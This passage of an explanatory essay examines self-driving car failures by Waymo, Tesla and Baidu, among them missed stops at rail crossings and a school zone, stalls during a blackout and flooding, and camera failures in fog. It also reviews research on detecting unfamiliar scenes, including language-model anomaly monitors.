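After the June recall, Koopman, in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, asked why Waymo struggled to make such fixes work, and whether end-to-end learning was to blame. The suspicion is reasonable, because an engineer can change one rule in a conventional program and leave the others alone, whereas retraining a network on more closed lanes may not produce the intended change and may alter its behaviour elsewhere. But the Bay Area events don't support the suspicion much, because Waymo's response to the Phoenix events relied at least partly on better information about closures. The incidents after the June software update are better evidence, but their cause is not public.

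### Railway crossings

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) has repeatedly failed to stop at railway crossings, according to drivers using it. It is a driver-assistance system, so in every case a human was responsible for watching the road and stopping. Most of the evidence consists of these drivers' accounts and videos.

A video from March 2026 shows a Tesla turning onto a road, heading for a railway crossing as the arms come down, and breaking through them at 23 mph. The driver got clear of the tracks before the train arrived. Jalopnik's *Stopping Safely At A Railroad Crossing Still Too Much* blames the driver for failing to supervise, but also criticises Tesla for marketing the system as more capable than it is.

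In August Lei Xing, who co-hosts a podcast on Chinese electric cars, posted a video of his Tesla approaching a railway crossing at about 9 mph. The warning lights were flashing, and the train was in view and sounding its horn. The car slowed briefly, then tried to cross, and Xing braked. The source is 凤凰网's *特斯拉车主拍下惊险一幕！FSD自动驾驶时无视红灯 差点撞向火车* (2026), a Chinese summary of a report by the electric-car site Electrek. The summary also places the March incident in West Covina, California, and describes another in Texas a month later, in which a Tesla broke a crossing arm seconds before a train came and the owner accelerated to get across.

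Nobody outside Tesla can tell from these videos what the software registered. The car in August may have slowed for the lights, or only for the bumpy rails. The car in March evidently did not treat the arms as a reason to stop, whether or not it had detected them.

A driver who sees the arms of a railway crossing coming down knows that an approaching train has triggered them. The arms are light enough for a car to break, and the danger is the train, which will come from the side along a track that may still be empty. Software that scored only the obstacles in its lane could therefore find very little reason to stop.

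凤凰网 notes that Tesla promised, in its release notes for version 14.3, better handling of unusual objects that extend, hang or lean into the car's path. Xing's car had the later version 14.3.7. A lowered arm fits Tesla's description, as 凤凰网 argues. 凤凰网 argues that a passing train does too, but Xing's car mainly needed to respond to the lights and to a train that had not yet reached the road.

#### Reports and findings

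NBC News counted more than 40 cases of Teslas failing at railway crossings. The count suggests a recurring problem, but calculating a failure rate would also require the number of crossings that Teslas handled correctly, and drivers rarely post videos of those. Confirming that the software was in control and the driver wasn't pressing the accelerator would require data from each car.

In Pennsylvania in 2025, a Tesla turned onto railway tracks and a train hit it. The software may have mistaken the tracks for a road, which is a different error from ignoring a signal to stop.

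NHTSA opened an investigation of Full Self-Driving in October 2025, after 58 reports of traffic violations, including running red lights and driving into oncoming lanes. The agency's count later reached 80, and the investigation covers about 2.9 million cars. None of these figures is a count of failures at railway crossings, and opening an investigation does not mean that NHTSA has found a defect. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal had separately urged NHTSA in September 2025 to investigate the system's failures at railway crossings.

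### School drop-off

At about 8:30 am on January 23, 2026, a Waymo car dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. It then turned left and drove north along 24th Street at 17 mph. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old pupil got out of the far side of the last one, went around its front and ran across the road from behind a large Chevrolet Suburban.

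The car braked but hit her with its front end, near the right headlight. She fell, got up and walked to the kerb with minor injuries. The car stopped almost at once and stayed in its lane until a remote agent directed it to the kerb. These facts come from the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The NTSB has not determined the cause, and NHTSA has opened its own investigation.

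The software therefore responded once it could detect the child. Tesla's system did worse in a test staged by the Dawn Project, a group led by the Tesla critic Dan O'Dowd. Jalopnik reports that a Tesla drove past a stopped school bus and hit a child-sized dummy that its software had detected.

It is an open question whether the Waymo car that hit a child in Santa Monica should already have been going more slowly. The limit was 25 mph at that point, but a 15 mph zone had ended only about 40 feet earlier. A driver who connected the queue of cars with the school and the time of day would infer that the cars were bringing children, and that a child might get out and run across the road from behind them, where she couldn't see. There is no public information on whether the car was going 8 mph below the limit because its software was being cautious or because it was still accelerating after the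 turn.

Waymo has said that its car slowed to under 6 mph before contact and that, according to its own model, an attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 mph. The NTSB's preliminary account confirms neither figure. The comparison is about how quickly each driver reacts after the child appears, apparently from the same starting speed, so it doesn't show whether an attentive person would have been driving at 17 mph beside that queue.

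Waymo's figures also allow a rough estimate of what a lower speed would have done. By the stopping formula, braking distance is proportional to the drop in the square of the speed. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph gives

$$17^2 - 6^2 = 253$$

while stopping completely from 15 mph needs only $15^2 = 225$. If the car had been doing 15 mph, had first detected the child from the same distance, and had reacted and braked equally well, it would have stopped before reaching her. This holds for any contact speed below 8 mph. The car would also have covered less ground before it began to brake, and the child, who was already most of the way across its front, would have had more time to get clear. So on the company's own figures, a car that kept to 15 mph for a little longer would probably have avoided the collision.

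### Analogy or a simpler fault

One can test whether poor analogy explains a failure by asking whether a different threshold, map or sensor would have prevented it without changing how the software understood the scene.

In San Antonio, a lower threshold for stopping would have kept the car out of the water without any comparison to a known flood, because the software had already determined that the lane might be impassable. Relations matter more for avoiding needless stops. With a lower threshold, the software has to distinguish deep water from shallow so that it doesn't stop for every puddle. A submerged kerb is good evidence of depth, but a map of road heights or a sensor that measured depth could also provide that evidence.

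A better map would also have prevented the Phoenix events, because the crews had planned those closures in advance, but it wouldn't help with a lane police had closed a minute ago. For the Bay Area events, the diagnosis depends on which half of Waymo's "and/or" applies. If the software recognised the closure but gave priority to something else, the ranking was wrong. If it registered the cones but not the closure, it missed the relation between them, and Mitchell's account fits well.

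The police slowdown in November is a better example for her argument. There was apparently no sign or row of cones, only police vehicles holding back the traffic. A driver who had never seen this could understand that the police were using their cars as a road crew uses cones, which is a conceptual slippage. Even so, a rule against using the shoulder to overtake police would have kept the Waymo car behind them.

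The railway crossings support the analogy argument least, because flashing lights and lowered arms are standard signals and there are plenty of crossings to learn from. A car that drives through a crossing despite these signals needs better detection, or training that gives the signals more weight. Tesla's system uses no high-definition maps. A map of crossings would show the software where to look for the lights, but not whether they were flashing.

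In Santa Monica, the software may have missed what the queue meant, but a map and a clock would probably have been enough. Engineers could have the car keep to 15 mph for another 100 m beyond a school zone at drop-off time, which would add less than two seconds to the trip compared with 17 mph. The rule would not cover a queue of parents outside a hall where a children's party was ending, unless someone had planned for that case too. A driver who knew what happens outside schools would recognise the danger outside the hall without a sign or a map.

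## Stopping when nothing calls for it

Having a car stop for anything its software cannot interpret would be a simple remedy for missed stops, and it would have kept the car in San Antonio out of the water. But a car may also stop because its software has misinterpreted something. Mitchell (2023), in *AI's challenge of understanding the world*, describes a Twitter post by a Tesla owner whose car kept stopping abruptly at one spot for no apparent reason. The owner then noticed a roadside billboard showing a sheriff holding up a stop sign.

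The only evidence is the owner's post, and he apparently inferred the cause from where the car stopped. Still, software that relies on surface similarity could plausibly make this mistake. The picture looks like a stop sign, but nobody is at the road telling drivers to stop. Software that ignores the relation between the person signalling and the driver can stop for the pictured sheriff. It can also drive past an adult with a raised hand beside a van full of children, because she isn't holding a red octagon.

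Mitchell had given other examples in an essay that The Next Web republished as *Snowmen can’t walk — but your Tesla thinks they can* (2021). A driver will probably stop for a dog in the road but drive towards a flock of pigeons, knowing that the birds will fly off. She might drive through a pile of snow but steer round a snowman. Software that treats everything of a certain size as an obstacle will brake for the pigeons and the pile of snow. If engineers fix this by making the software ignore snow, the car will hit the snowman.

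Mitchell offers these as illustrations and does not report a car that made either mistake. The pigeons are the weaker example, because they are common enough for a system to learn from driving data that they scatter, while a snowman in the road is rare. She added that the most common accident involving self-driving cars was a human driver hitting one from behind, and connected this with unexpected braking. People also hit cars that have stopped for good reason, so not all of these accidents are caused by needless stops.

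### How much doubt justifies a stop

The comparison that applied to floodwater works for any doubtful scene. Let $p$ be the probability that the scene calls for stopping, $M$ the cost of a missed stop and $N$ the cost of a needless one. As with the flood, stopping is the better choice when

$$p > \frac{N}{N+M}$$

Suppose that $M$ is 1,000 and $N$ is 1, perhaps on a quiet street where a needless stop delays the passengers by a few seconds. The threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.1 per cent. On a fast road, the driver behind may not be able to stop in time, so $N$ might be 200, which raises the threshold to 200/1,200, or about 17 per cent. These values are illustrative. Only their ratio matters, so the threshold would not change if speed made both errors worse by the same factor.

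In scenes right at the first threshold, the car makes 1,000 needless stops for each necessary one. At the second, it makes five. A car that stopped for anything its software could not recognise would in effect have a threshold of zero, which is correct only if needless stops do no harm.

The rule leaves out options between stopping and driving on that are sometimes available, such as slowing down or pulling onto the shoulder, where a needless stop does less harm. Pulling over can also be a mistake, as it was when the Cruise car had a woman underneath it. The rule also treats $N$ as fixed, but a needless stop does more harm the longer the car stands still and the more cars stop with it. The software therefore has to keep reconsidering whether to stay stopped.

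### Phantom braking and two fatal crashes

Phantom braking is sudden braking with no visible cause. NHTSA began investigating it in Tesla's 2021 and 2022 Model 3 and Model Y cars on February 16, 2022, after 354 complaints (NHTSA, *Unexpected Brake Activation*, 2022). The complaints centred on Autopilot, Full Self-Driving and the cruise control (The Brake Report, *NHTSA closes Tesla phantom braking probe*). NHTSA distinguished these systems from automatic emergency braking, which gives audible and visual warnings when it intervenes.

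NHTSA closed the investigation on June 29, 2026. Its closing summary, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), covers 695,000 cars and lists 25,900 incidents, mostly from reports Tesla supplied, but no crashes or injuries. OECD's *US Regulators Close Tesla Phantom Braking Investigation After AI Software Updates* (2026) adds that reports had dropped sharply and that the safety risk appeared low. According to The Brake Report, the decline coincided with software updates in February and March 2022 and with Tesla's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone.

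The large number of incidents without a crash suggests that brief needless braking usually does little harm. But these cars had a human driver who could press the accelerator, whereas a driverless car may stay where it stopped. The figures also don't show why the braking became rarer. Tesla may have improved its cars' recognition of the road ahead, or it may have raised the threshold for braking, which would have made missed stops more likely. We would need a count of missed stops over the same period to tell which.

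Two people died in October 2025 in Teslas that had stopped in freeway lanes. Electrek's *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway* describes the first crash, at about 9:25 pm on October 6 on Interstate 4 in Florida. A lorry tried to avoid the stopped car but clipped it and pushed it into a second lorry, killing the Tesla's 43-year-old driver. The Florida Highway Patrol said it did not know why the car had stopped. In the second crash, just after 3 am on October 31 in Mesa, Arizona, a pickup truck hit a stopped Tesla from behind, according to The Next Web's *Tesla’s driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*.

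The crashes drew wider attention in September 2026, when TechRadar's *Tesla Autopilot and FSD face fresh scrutiny after two fatal freeway crashes* and other articles covered Electrek's reporting. Electrek had matched the crashes to reports that Tesla filed with NHTSA, in the Florida case by comparing the city, car model, month and time of day. In both reports, Tesla recorded its driver-assistance system as "Verified Engaged" and the car's speed as 0 mph.

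Nobody has publicly established that the system caused either car to stop. Companies must report any crash in which driver assistance was engaged within 30 seconds of impact, so the entry doesn't show what happened when the car slowed down. In the Florida report, Tesla blacked out its account of the crash and the software version, so it's unclear whether the car was using Autopilot or Full Self-Driving. Electrek considers phantom braking the obvious possible cause but acknowledges that a medical emergency could also explain the stop. The Arizona driver may have fallen asleep, since it was 3 am.

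If a driver had lost consciousness, the car should have stopped, but not in a live lane. Either way, the stopped car became a hazard. NHTSA's finding of no crashes doesn't apply to these two cars, because both were 2020 models and its phantom-braking investigation covered only 2021 and 2022 models. Electrek also says it has published footage of phantom braking that caused an eight-car pile-up.

### San Francisco without traffic lights

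On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. A traffic light without power calls for a stop, but only a short one. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat dark signals as four-way stops, where drivers take turns. This is also an analogy, though engineers wrote it into the software in advance. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the software sometimes sent requests for remote staff to confirm its choice, and so many arrived at once that some cars were left waiting in the road.

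Waymo disclosed some figures to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) repeats them: 829 Waymo cars were operating in the affected area between noon and 11 pm, and they stalled for more than two minutes 1,593 times. That is nearly two stoppages per car. In 96 per cent of cases, the car eventually continued without anyone having to retrieve it. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, puts the number of manual retrievals at 63 or more. (It also refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, apparently confusing the number of stoppages with the number of cars.)

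One car waiting two minutes at a junction is a nuisance, but the harm was greater here because hundreds of cars with the same software reached the same kind of junction on the same afternoon. Smith noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so Waymo might have had to free certain cars first, which he thought would be difficult for a company that treats each car as independent. If engineers set the threshold for stopping on the assumption that traffic will flow round a single stopped car, it is too low for a fleet that may stop all at once.

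#### Fire engines and an ambulance

The city identified three cases in which Waymo cars hindered the fire department that day. The first crew reached the burning substation at 2:20 pm, found a Waymo car blocking traffic, and had to move it to make room for other crews. An ambulance that set out at 5:14 pm met a disabled Waymo car on the way and arrived 40 minutes late. At about 5:40 pm, another Waymo car completely blocked Grant Avenue and stopped a crew on its way to a building fire.

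Before that, the city had twice messaged robotaxi companies to avoid the area of the building fire. A dispatcher who then called Waymo's line for emergency services was still on hold at 5:53 pm, 21 minutes after the first message. Dispatchers called the line 31 times between about 3 and 8 pm, and one call lasted 53 minutes. According to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026), Waymo told the commission that its cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances".

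The city's records are consistent with Waymo's description, but SFMTA considers them incomplete because staff have more urgent work than writing reports during an emergency. It also cautions that the effects of the stalled cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut. Even a complete count of obstructions would be a poor measure of the harm they caused. If a patient's life depends on the ambulance, a needless stop may do as much harm as a missed one. Setting $N$ equal to $M$ in the formula raises the threshold to 50 per cent.

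Stopping also does more harm in an emergency because crews are busier. San Francisco's fire department received 801 calls in 24 hours, 58 per cent more than on an average day. When a car blocks them, firefighters first try hand signals, then talk to the company through the car's speaker or microphone. If staff cannot move the car remotely, the firefighters may have to move it themselves.

### Flooded streets in San Francisco

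Waymo's cars blocked San Francisco's streets again during a storm on November 18, 2026. The company had already cut the number of cars on the road, and it paused the whole Bay Area service at about 11 am. Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026) cites the mayor's count of at least five cars stuck in flooded streets. One passenger waited half an hour at a flooded junction before Waymo's staff could get her car into the right-hand lane. The service resumed the next day.

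Some of these cars may have stopped needlessly. According to Infobae, a stopped Waymo car at Oak and Cole Streets blocked the lane with the shallowest water. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) describes videos of other cars driving round a Waymo car in a flooded crosswalk. But CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* describes a car on Bayshore Boulevard as "disabled", so the water may have stopped some cars whatever their software was doing. A car that got stuck after driving into deep water had failed to stop when it should have.

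In San Antonio, by contrast, the car had driven into deep water. Waymo may have lowered its threshold for stopping after that incident, but it has not said so. The defect it reported in San Antonio affected only faster roads, so its cars may have been stopping for water on slower city streets all along.

### A lost connection in Wuhan

On the evening of March 31, 2026, at least 100 robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) reports that the doors could be opened from inside, but some passengers were afraid to get out into heavy traffic. Local media reported that people were stuck for nearly two hours. Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (2026) reports that police recorded no injuries, though online videos showed other vehicles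 hitting stopped robotaxis from behind.

Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the cars had more likely lost contact with Baidu's central system than had a driving software failure. 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese commentary, goes further and states that the lost connection triggered the cars' minimal-risk strategy of stopping where they were. If so, the software had not misread the road, and better recognition would not have prevented the stop. The fault would lie in a fallback that treated stopping on an elevated ring road as safe. Neither Baidu nor the government had publicly explained the cause by late July.

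The authorities responded by suspending new robotaxi licences in April, according to unnamed people quoted in The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. The suspension kept companies from adding cars or entering new cities but did not halt robotaxis across the country. Baidu's operations in Wuhan stopped, while its rivals Pony AI and WeRide said their existing services were running normally.

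Some cities began issuing licences again after an industry-wide safety review ended in late June, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). Wuhan residents had posted videos since early July of Baidu's cars back on the streets, some with safety drivers. But on July 9, 凤凰网科技 reported that most of the Wuhan fleet was still parked under covers. It also reported that a draft national standard would require an automated driving system to handle the situation safely by itself when its connection or remote assistance fails.

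### What better recognition would change

Engineers can reduce one kind of error by moving the threshold, but this makes the other kind more common. Better recognition can reduce both, because it changes the probabilities that the software compares with the threshold.

Suppose a car meets 1,000 scenes that look alike to its software, and ten of them call for stopping. The software gives every scene a 1 per cent probability of calling for a stop, so whatever the threshold, the car stops in all of them or in none. Now suppose better recognition picks out 30 of the scenes, including nine of the ten that call for stopping. The probability is then 30 per cent in that group and about 0.1 per cent in the other 970. The table gives the total loss under each policy, with $M$ at 1,000 as before.

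| What the car does | Quiet street ($N$ = 1) | Fast road ($N$ = 200) |
|---|---|---|
| Stops in all 1,000 scenes | 990 | 198,000 |
| Drives on in all 1,000 scenes | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Stops only in the 30 it picks out | 1,021 | 5,200 |

On the fast road, the better software cuts the total harm almost by half, making 21 needless stops and missing one stopping situation instead of ten. On the quiet street, the car should still stop in every scene, because 969 more needless stops do slightly less harm than one missed stop. Stopping whenever in doubt is therefore a reasonable policy where stops are short and do little harm. Recognition matters most where needless stops and missed stops both do a lot of harm.

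Waymo's response to the power cut was partly an improvement of this kind. It began giving its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". A single dark signal could mean several things, but if the software has data showing that the whole district has lost power, there is less reason to request confirmation from a person. Waymo also said it was revising the rules for when a car requests confirmation, which may amount to moving a threshold.

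The Tesla owner's billboard shows why such information has to be about the right thing. If Tesla had its cars ignore stop signs at that spot, the needless stops would end, but the cars would also drive past a real sheriff holding up a stop sign under the billboard. To get both cases right, the software has to distinguish a man in an advertisement from a man directing traffic.

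## Noticing that a scene is unfamiliar and asking a human

A car can be safe in a scene it doesn't understand if its software can detect that the scene is unfamiliar. The car can then slow down, stop or ask a person what to do. To detect unfamiliarity, the software needs only a measure of how far the new scene differs from those it has already handled, not an analogy to a known situation. Engineers call this out-of-distribution detection, after the distribution, or range, of the training data.

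### Four measures of unfamiliarity

The classifier's own confidence is the measure of unfamiliarity that takes the least computation. For example, the software can treat an object as unfamiliar if no category gets a share above 60 per cent. This works for objects that fall between two known categories, but fails for something like the rolled-up carpet, which got a share of 93 per cent for "pedestrian". It also raises false alarms about ordinary objects that are far away or half hidden.

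Engineers can also look inside the network, which converts each image into a list of numbers, called features, before it assigns a label. They record the features of many ordinary scenes and measure how far a new scene lies from them. The Mahalanobis distance scales each difference by how much that feature normally varies:

$$D = \sqrt{(\mathbf{f}-\boldsymbol{\mu})^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(\mathbf{f}-\boldsymbol{\mu})}$$

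Here $\mathbf{f}$ holds the features of the new scene, $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ their averages over ordinary scenes, and $\Sigma$ their usual spread. Suppose there are two unrelated features. One typically varies by 10 and is 20 away from its average, and the other typically varies by 1 and is 5 away. Dividing each difference by the feature's typical variation gives 2 and 5, so the distance is $\sqrt{4+25}$, or about 5.4. The method fails when the features don't capture whatever makes the scene dangerous. It can also flag a harmless street because the buildings look unfamiliar.

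Another method is to train several networks on the same task from different random starting points and compare their answers. The networks usually agree on scenes that resemble many training examples. On other scenes, each network extrapolates differently, so a wide spread in their answers signals that the scene is unfamiliar. But networks trained on the same data may learn the same shortcut. For example, five networks that react only to large yellow vehicles will all miss children climbing out of a white van, and because the networks agree, the software won't flag the scene as unfamiliar. Running five networks also takes about five times as much computing as running one.

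An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds the image from it. Training minimises the reconstruction error $\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2$, the sum of the squared differences between the original pixels $x$ and the rebuilt ones $\hat{x}$. The network becomes good at rebuilding images like those it trained on, so a large error suggests something new. But the error also depends on how detailed the image is. A tree in full leaf can be hard to rebuild even if trees are common in the training images, and a smooth sheet of floodwater may be easy to rebuild even if the network has never seen one.

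Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models*, tested an autoencoder on a simulated robot arm that puts coloured blocks into bowls. In 250 trials they added an object that could pass for a block or a bowl, such as a spatula with a square purple head, and in another 250 they added one that couldn't. The autoencoder flagged 51 per cent of the confusing objects and 24 per cent of the harmless ones. A language model that read a description of each scene flagged 86 and 16 per cent. The comparison somewhat favours the language model, because the simulator gave it an accurate description while the autoencoder worked from images.

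### Familiar objects in an unfamiliar relation

The group, based mainly at Stanford University, was responding to two kinds of failure that Tesla drivers had reported. In one, a lorry was carrying unlit traffic lights, and the display in the car behind showed a stream of traffic lights flying past. In the other, cars braked for pictures of stop signs on billboards. Elhafsi and colleagues call such a scene a semantic anomaly, because every object in it is familiar and only the combination is unusual.

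Brusnicki, Pop and colleagues (2025), in *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?*, give a formal definition. Let $R(o_i, o_j)$ be the relation between two objects in a scene, and let $\mathcal{C}$ be the set of relations that are normal on a road. The scene is a semantic anomaly if

$$R(o_i, o_j) \notin \mathcal{C} \quad \text{for at least one pair of objects.}$$

Traffic lights and lorries are both common, but "carried on" is not a normal relation between them.

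All four measures can miss the lorry. The classifier correctly identifies the objects as traffic lights, with high confidence. If the scene's features mostly record which objects are present, they lie close to those of an ordinary junction. Several networks would give the same answer, and an autoencoder that has learned to rebuild lights and lorries can rebuild both here. According to Elhafsi and colleagues, common driving datasets don't distinguish working traffic lights from those a driver should disregard, so even a network that estimates its own uncertainty perfectly could report the lights with full confidence.

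The definition has limits. Nobody has a complete list of normal relations, so in practice a language model has to judge what is normal. Comparing two objects at a time may also miss a danger that involves three or four, such as an adult holding up a hand to a driver because children may cross. And a scene can call for stopping without containing any anomaly, as when people get out of a van or a school bus has its stop arms out.

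### Why most alarms are false

Novel scenes are rare, so even a good detector raises mostly false alarms. Suppose that 1 scene in 10,000 is novel, and that a detector catches 95 per cent of novel scenes but also flags 1 per cent of ordinary ones. Over a million scenes, it would catch 95 of the 100 novel scenes and raise 9,999 false alarms.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel scenes | 95 | 5 | 100 |
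| Ordinary scenes | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| All scenes | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are real, or 0.94 per cent. In general, if $r$ is the share of scenes that are novel, $c$ the share of those that the detector catches and $f$ its false-alarm rate, then

$$P(\text{novel} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{rc}{rc + (1-r)f}$$

If the car comes to a new scene every ten seconds, it gets an alarm about every 17 minutes but a real one only once in 29 hours of driving. A car that stopped at each alarm would make about two unexplained stops on a half-hour trip.

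Those stops might still be worthwhile on the quiet street described earlier, where the stopping threshold was about 0.1 per cent. On the fast road it was about 17 per cent, so the car should not stop for an alarm that is real less than 1 per cent of the time. This comparison assumes that every unfamiliar scene calls for stopping, but many are harmless, which further weakens the case for stopping.

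For half the alarms to be real, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about 1 in 10,500 without losing any real ones. Checking each flagged scene again with a slower method is more practical. If the second check keeps 89 per cent of the real alarms and 10 per cent of the false ones, and its errors are independent of the detector's, about 85 real alarms and 1,000 false ones remain. The share of real alarms rises to about 8 per cent.

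### Language models as monitors

Elhafsi and colleagues tested their language model in the driving simulator CARLA. Twice a second, an object detector turned the camera image into phrases that described each object and its setting. The researchers then prompted the language model to reason through the list and decide whether anything in it could confuse the car. For comparison, they also tested the Mahalanobis distance and SCOD, a method that estimates how uncertain a network's answer for the current image is, given its training data. They set both to raise a false alarm in 5 per cent of observations from ordinary drives. The table shows the percentage of anomalies each method caught and its false-alarm rate across all drives.

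| Method | Stop sign on a billboard | Traffic light on a truck | Strange object, such as an elephant | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 94 | 84 | 100 | 22 |
| SCOD | 13 | 63 | 7 | 7 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 31 | 47 | 67 | 21 |

The scoring makes detection rates look high for all three methods. A single alarm at any time while an anomaly was in view counted as catching it, whereas the group counted false alarms at every check. At two checks a second, a false-alarm rate of 22 per cent means a false alarm roughly every two seconds. If an anomaly stayed in view for five seconds, random alarms at that rate would catch it 92 per cent of the time, the same as the language model's overall score. But the Mahalanobis distance had almost the same false-alarm rate and caught only 48 per cent of anomalies overall, so the scoring alone probably doesn't explain the language model's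 lead.

Most of the language model's errors came from the object detector, which sometimes described a real stop sign as a picture on a billboard. With accurate descriptions from the simulator, the language model caught all 50 anomalies and its false-alarm rate fell to 8 per cent. But when it and SCOD both had false-alarm rates above 40 per cent, it flagged only 9 per cent of the object detector's own mistakes, while SCOD flagged 80 per cent. A car would therefore need both kinds of monitor.

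In these tests, the anomalies made the simulated car stop in unsafe places, such as the middle of a junction or a freeway. A monitor that responded to an alarm by stopping the car would have done the same harm, so the software also has to choose what to do about an alarm.

#### Choosing a fallback

*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) describes a system with a fast check and a slow one. The fast check converts a description of the scene into a list of numbers and compares it with stored lists from ordinary trips. If even the closest stored lists are too different, it raises an alarm. The slow check, a large language model, then determines whether the anomaly matters and, if so, selects one of several fallback manoeuvres.

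The planner has to keep those manoeuvres possible while the language model is working, so it plans several escape routes that share the same first few seconds and follows the shared part until the answer arrives. This usually means slowing down. The group's simulation allowed 1.5 seconds for an answer, but in their timing tests GPT-4 averaged 19 seconds when it reasoned step by step. A car at 40 mph travels about 340 m in that time. GPT-3.5 took about 3 seconds, and the fast check could run 20 times a second on a small onboard computer.

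Sinha and colleagues tested the fallback manoeuvres on a delivery drone rather than a car. In 500 simulated scenarios, the drone always reached the landing place the language model chose. A planner that waited for the alarm before searching for an escape route succeeded in 15 per cent of them. These figures measure how often the drone could still carry out the choice, not how often the choice was right. In a test on written descriptions of air-taxi flights, GPT-4 called for a fallback in 89 per cent of the dangerous anomalies and 10 per cent of the harmless ones.

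On simulated car scenes, the group tested only detection. A version of the fast check that used images directly caught 86 per cent of the anomalies with 5 per cent false alarms. When the researchers removed the routes with anomalies from its stored trips, its false-alarm rate rose to 57 per cent because it flagged ordinary streets it had never encountered. A robotaxi company that enters a new city would have this problem on every street. Comparing written descriptions avoided this problem. The best version that did so caught 95 per cent of the anomalies with 5 per cent false alarms, but it used the simulator's perfect lists of objects.

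#### Later monitors

Brusnicki and colleagues moved from simulated scenes to real photographs. Their method, SAVANT, first has a vision-language model describe four aspects of a scene separately: the street, the signs and signals, the moving objects, and the weather and light. The model then examines the photograph and the descriptions together for inconsistencies. SAVANT caught about 18.5 per cent more anomalies than simpler prompts did, but it took five queries per photograph. The group therefore used its labels to train a smaller model that answers in one query and can run locally.

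The small model caught 90.8 per cent of the anomalies and classified 93.8 per cent of all photographs correctly. The test set had equal numbers of normal and anomalous scenes, so these figures imply a false-alarm rate of about 3 per cent. If 1 scene in 10,000 were anomalous, as in the example above, only about 1 alarm in 350 would be real. Brusnicki and colleagues also left out changes over time, because earlier tests had shown that vision-language models handle them poorly. A monitor that examines single photographs can't distinguish a flashing lamp from one that is off.

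*A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes using several successive frames, along with information about the junction and the route. The software would compare the model's description with expectations, for example that the traffic lights at a junction are consistent with one another.

Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies*, changed the monitor to judge whether the car handles a scene properly, regardless of how unusual the scene is. Their vision-language model examines a video that ends before the outcome and predicts what the car ought to do. The monitor then compares that prediction with what the car did.

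The group tested this on 235 computer-generated clips from 15 families of scenarios. Going by their percentages, the car acted wrongly in 110 clips. The two-stage monitor caught 85 of these errors and raised 15 false alarms in the other 125 clips, while a model that judged the whole video at once caught 59 and raised 9. The two-stage monitor still missed nearly a quarter of the errors, and its false-alarm rate of 12 per cent is far too high for a car that stops at every alarm. But the approach could apply to a stopped school bus, which a detector of unfamiliar scenes is not designed to flag. The monitor needs some record of the car's movement before it can raise an alarm, so it is better suited to a car that is slowly setting off than to one that needs to brake immediately.

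### Tesla's cameras in glare and fog

Software also has to detect when the car's sensors stop providing good data. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) relies on cameras, which glare, fog or dust can blind. When Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021, it added software to detect poor visibility and warn the driver. NHTSA began investigating failures of that software in October 2024 and upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis on March 18, 2026. According to Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*, the agency has to complete this analysis before it can pursue a recall.

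NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) counts nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each one the system lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Just Auto reports that six additional crashes are under examination.

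In fog, "nothing detected" in a lane may only mean that the cameras can't see far enough. A human driver who can see 30 m slows down because of what might be beyond that. Software can do the same only if it represents how far the cameras can see as well as what they have detected.

Tesla began work on an update in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. By Tesla's own analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if it had been installed, which is a weaker claim than saying it would have prevented them. This also suggests that the update would have made no difference in the other six. NHTSA also believes that gaps in Tesla's data could have led the company to under-report such crashes.

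Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* blames the removal of radar, which works well in fog and glare. Radar would also have helped detect when the cameras were failing. If radar registers a vehicle ahead and the cameras don't, the disagreement is evidence that one of them has failed. Cameras facing the same fog, however, tend to fail together, as do networks that have learned the same shortcut.

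All of these cars had a human driver who could also see the fog, but a driver can see fog without knowing that it has blinded the system. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent to Tesla on July 2, notes that the drivers may have been unaware of this, or of their responsibility to step in. The agency asked Tesla to list the low-visibility conditions that the system cannot recognise. According to Jalopnik, the investigation now covers about 3.2 million vehicles.

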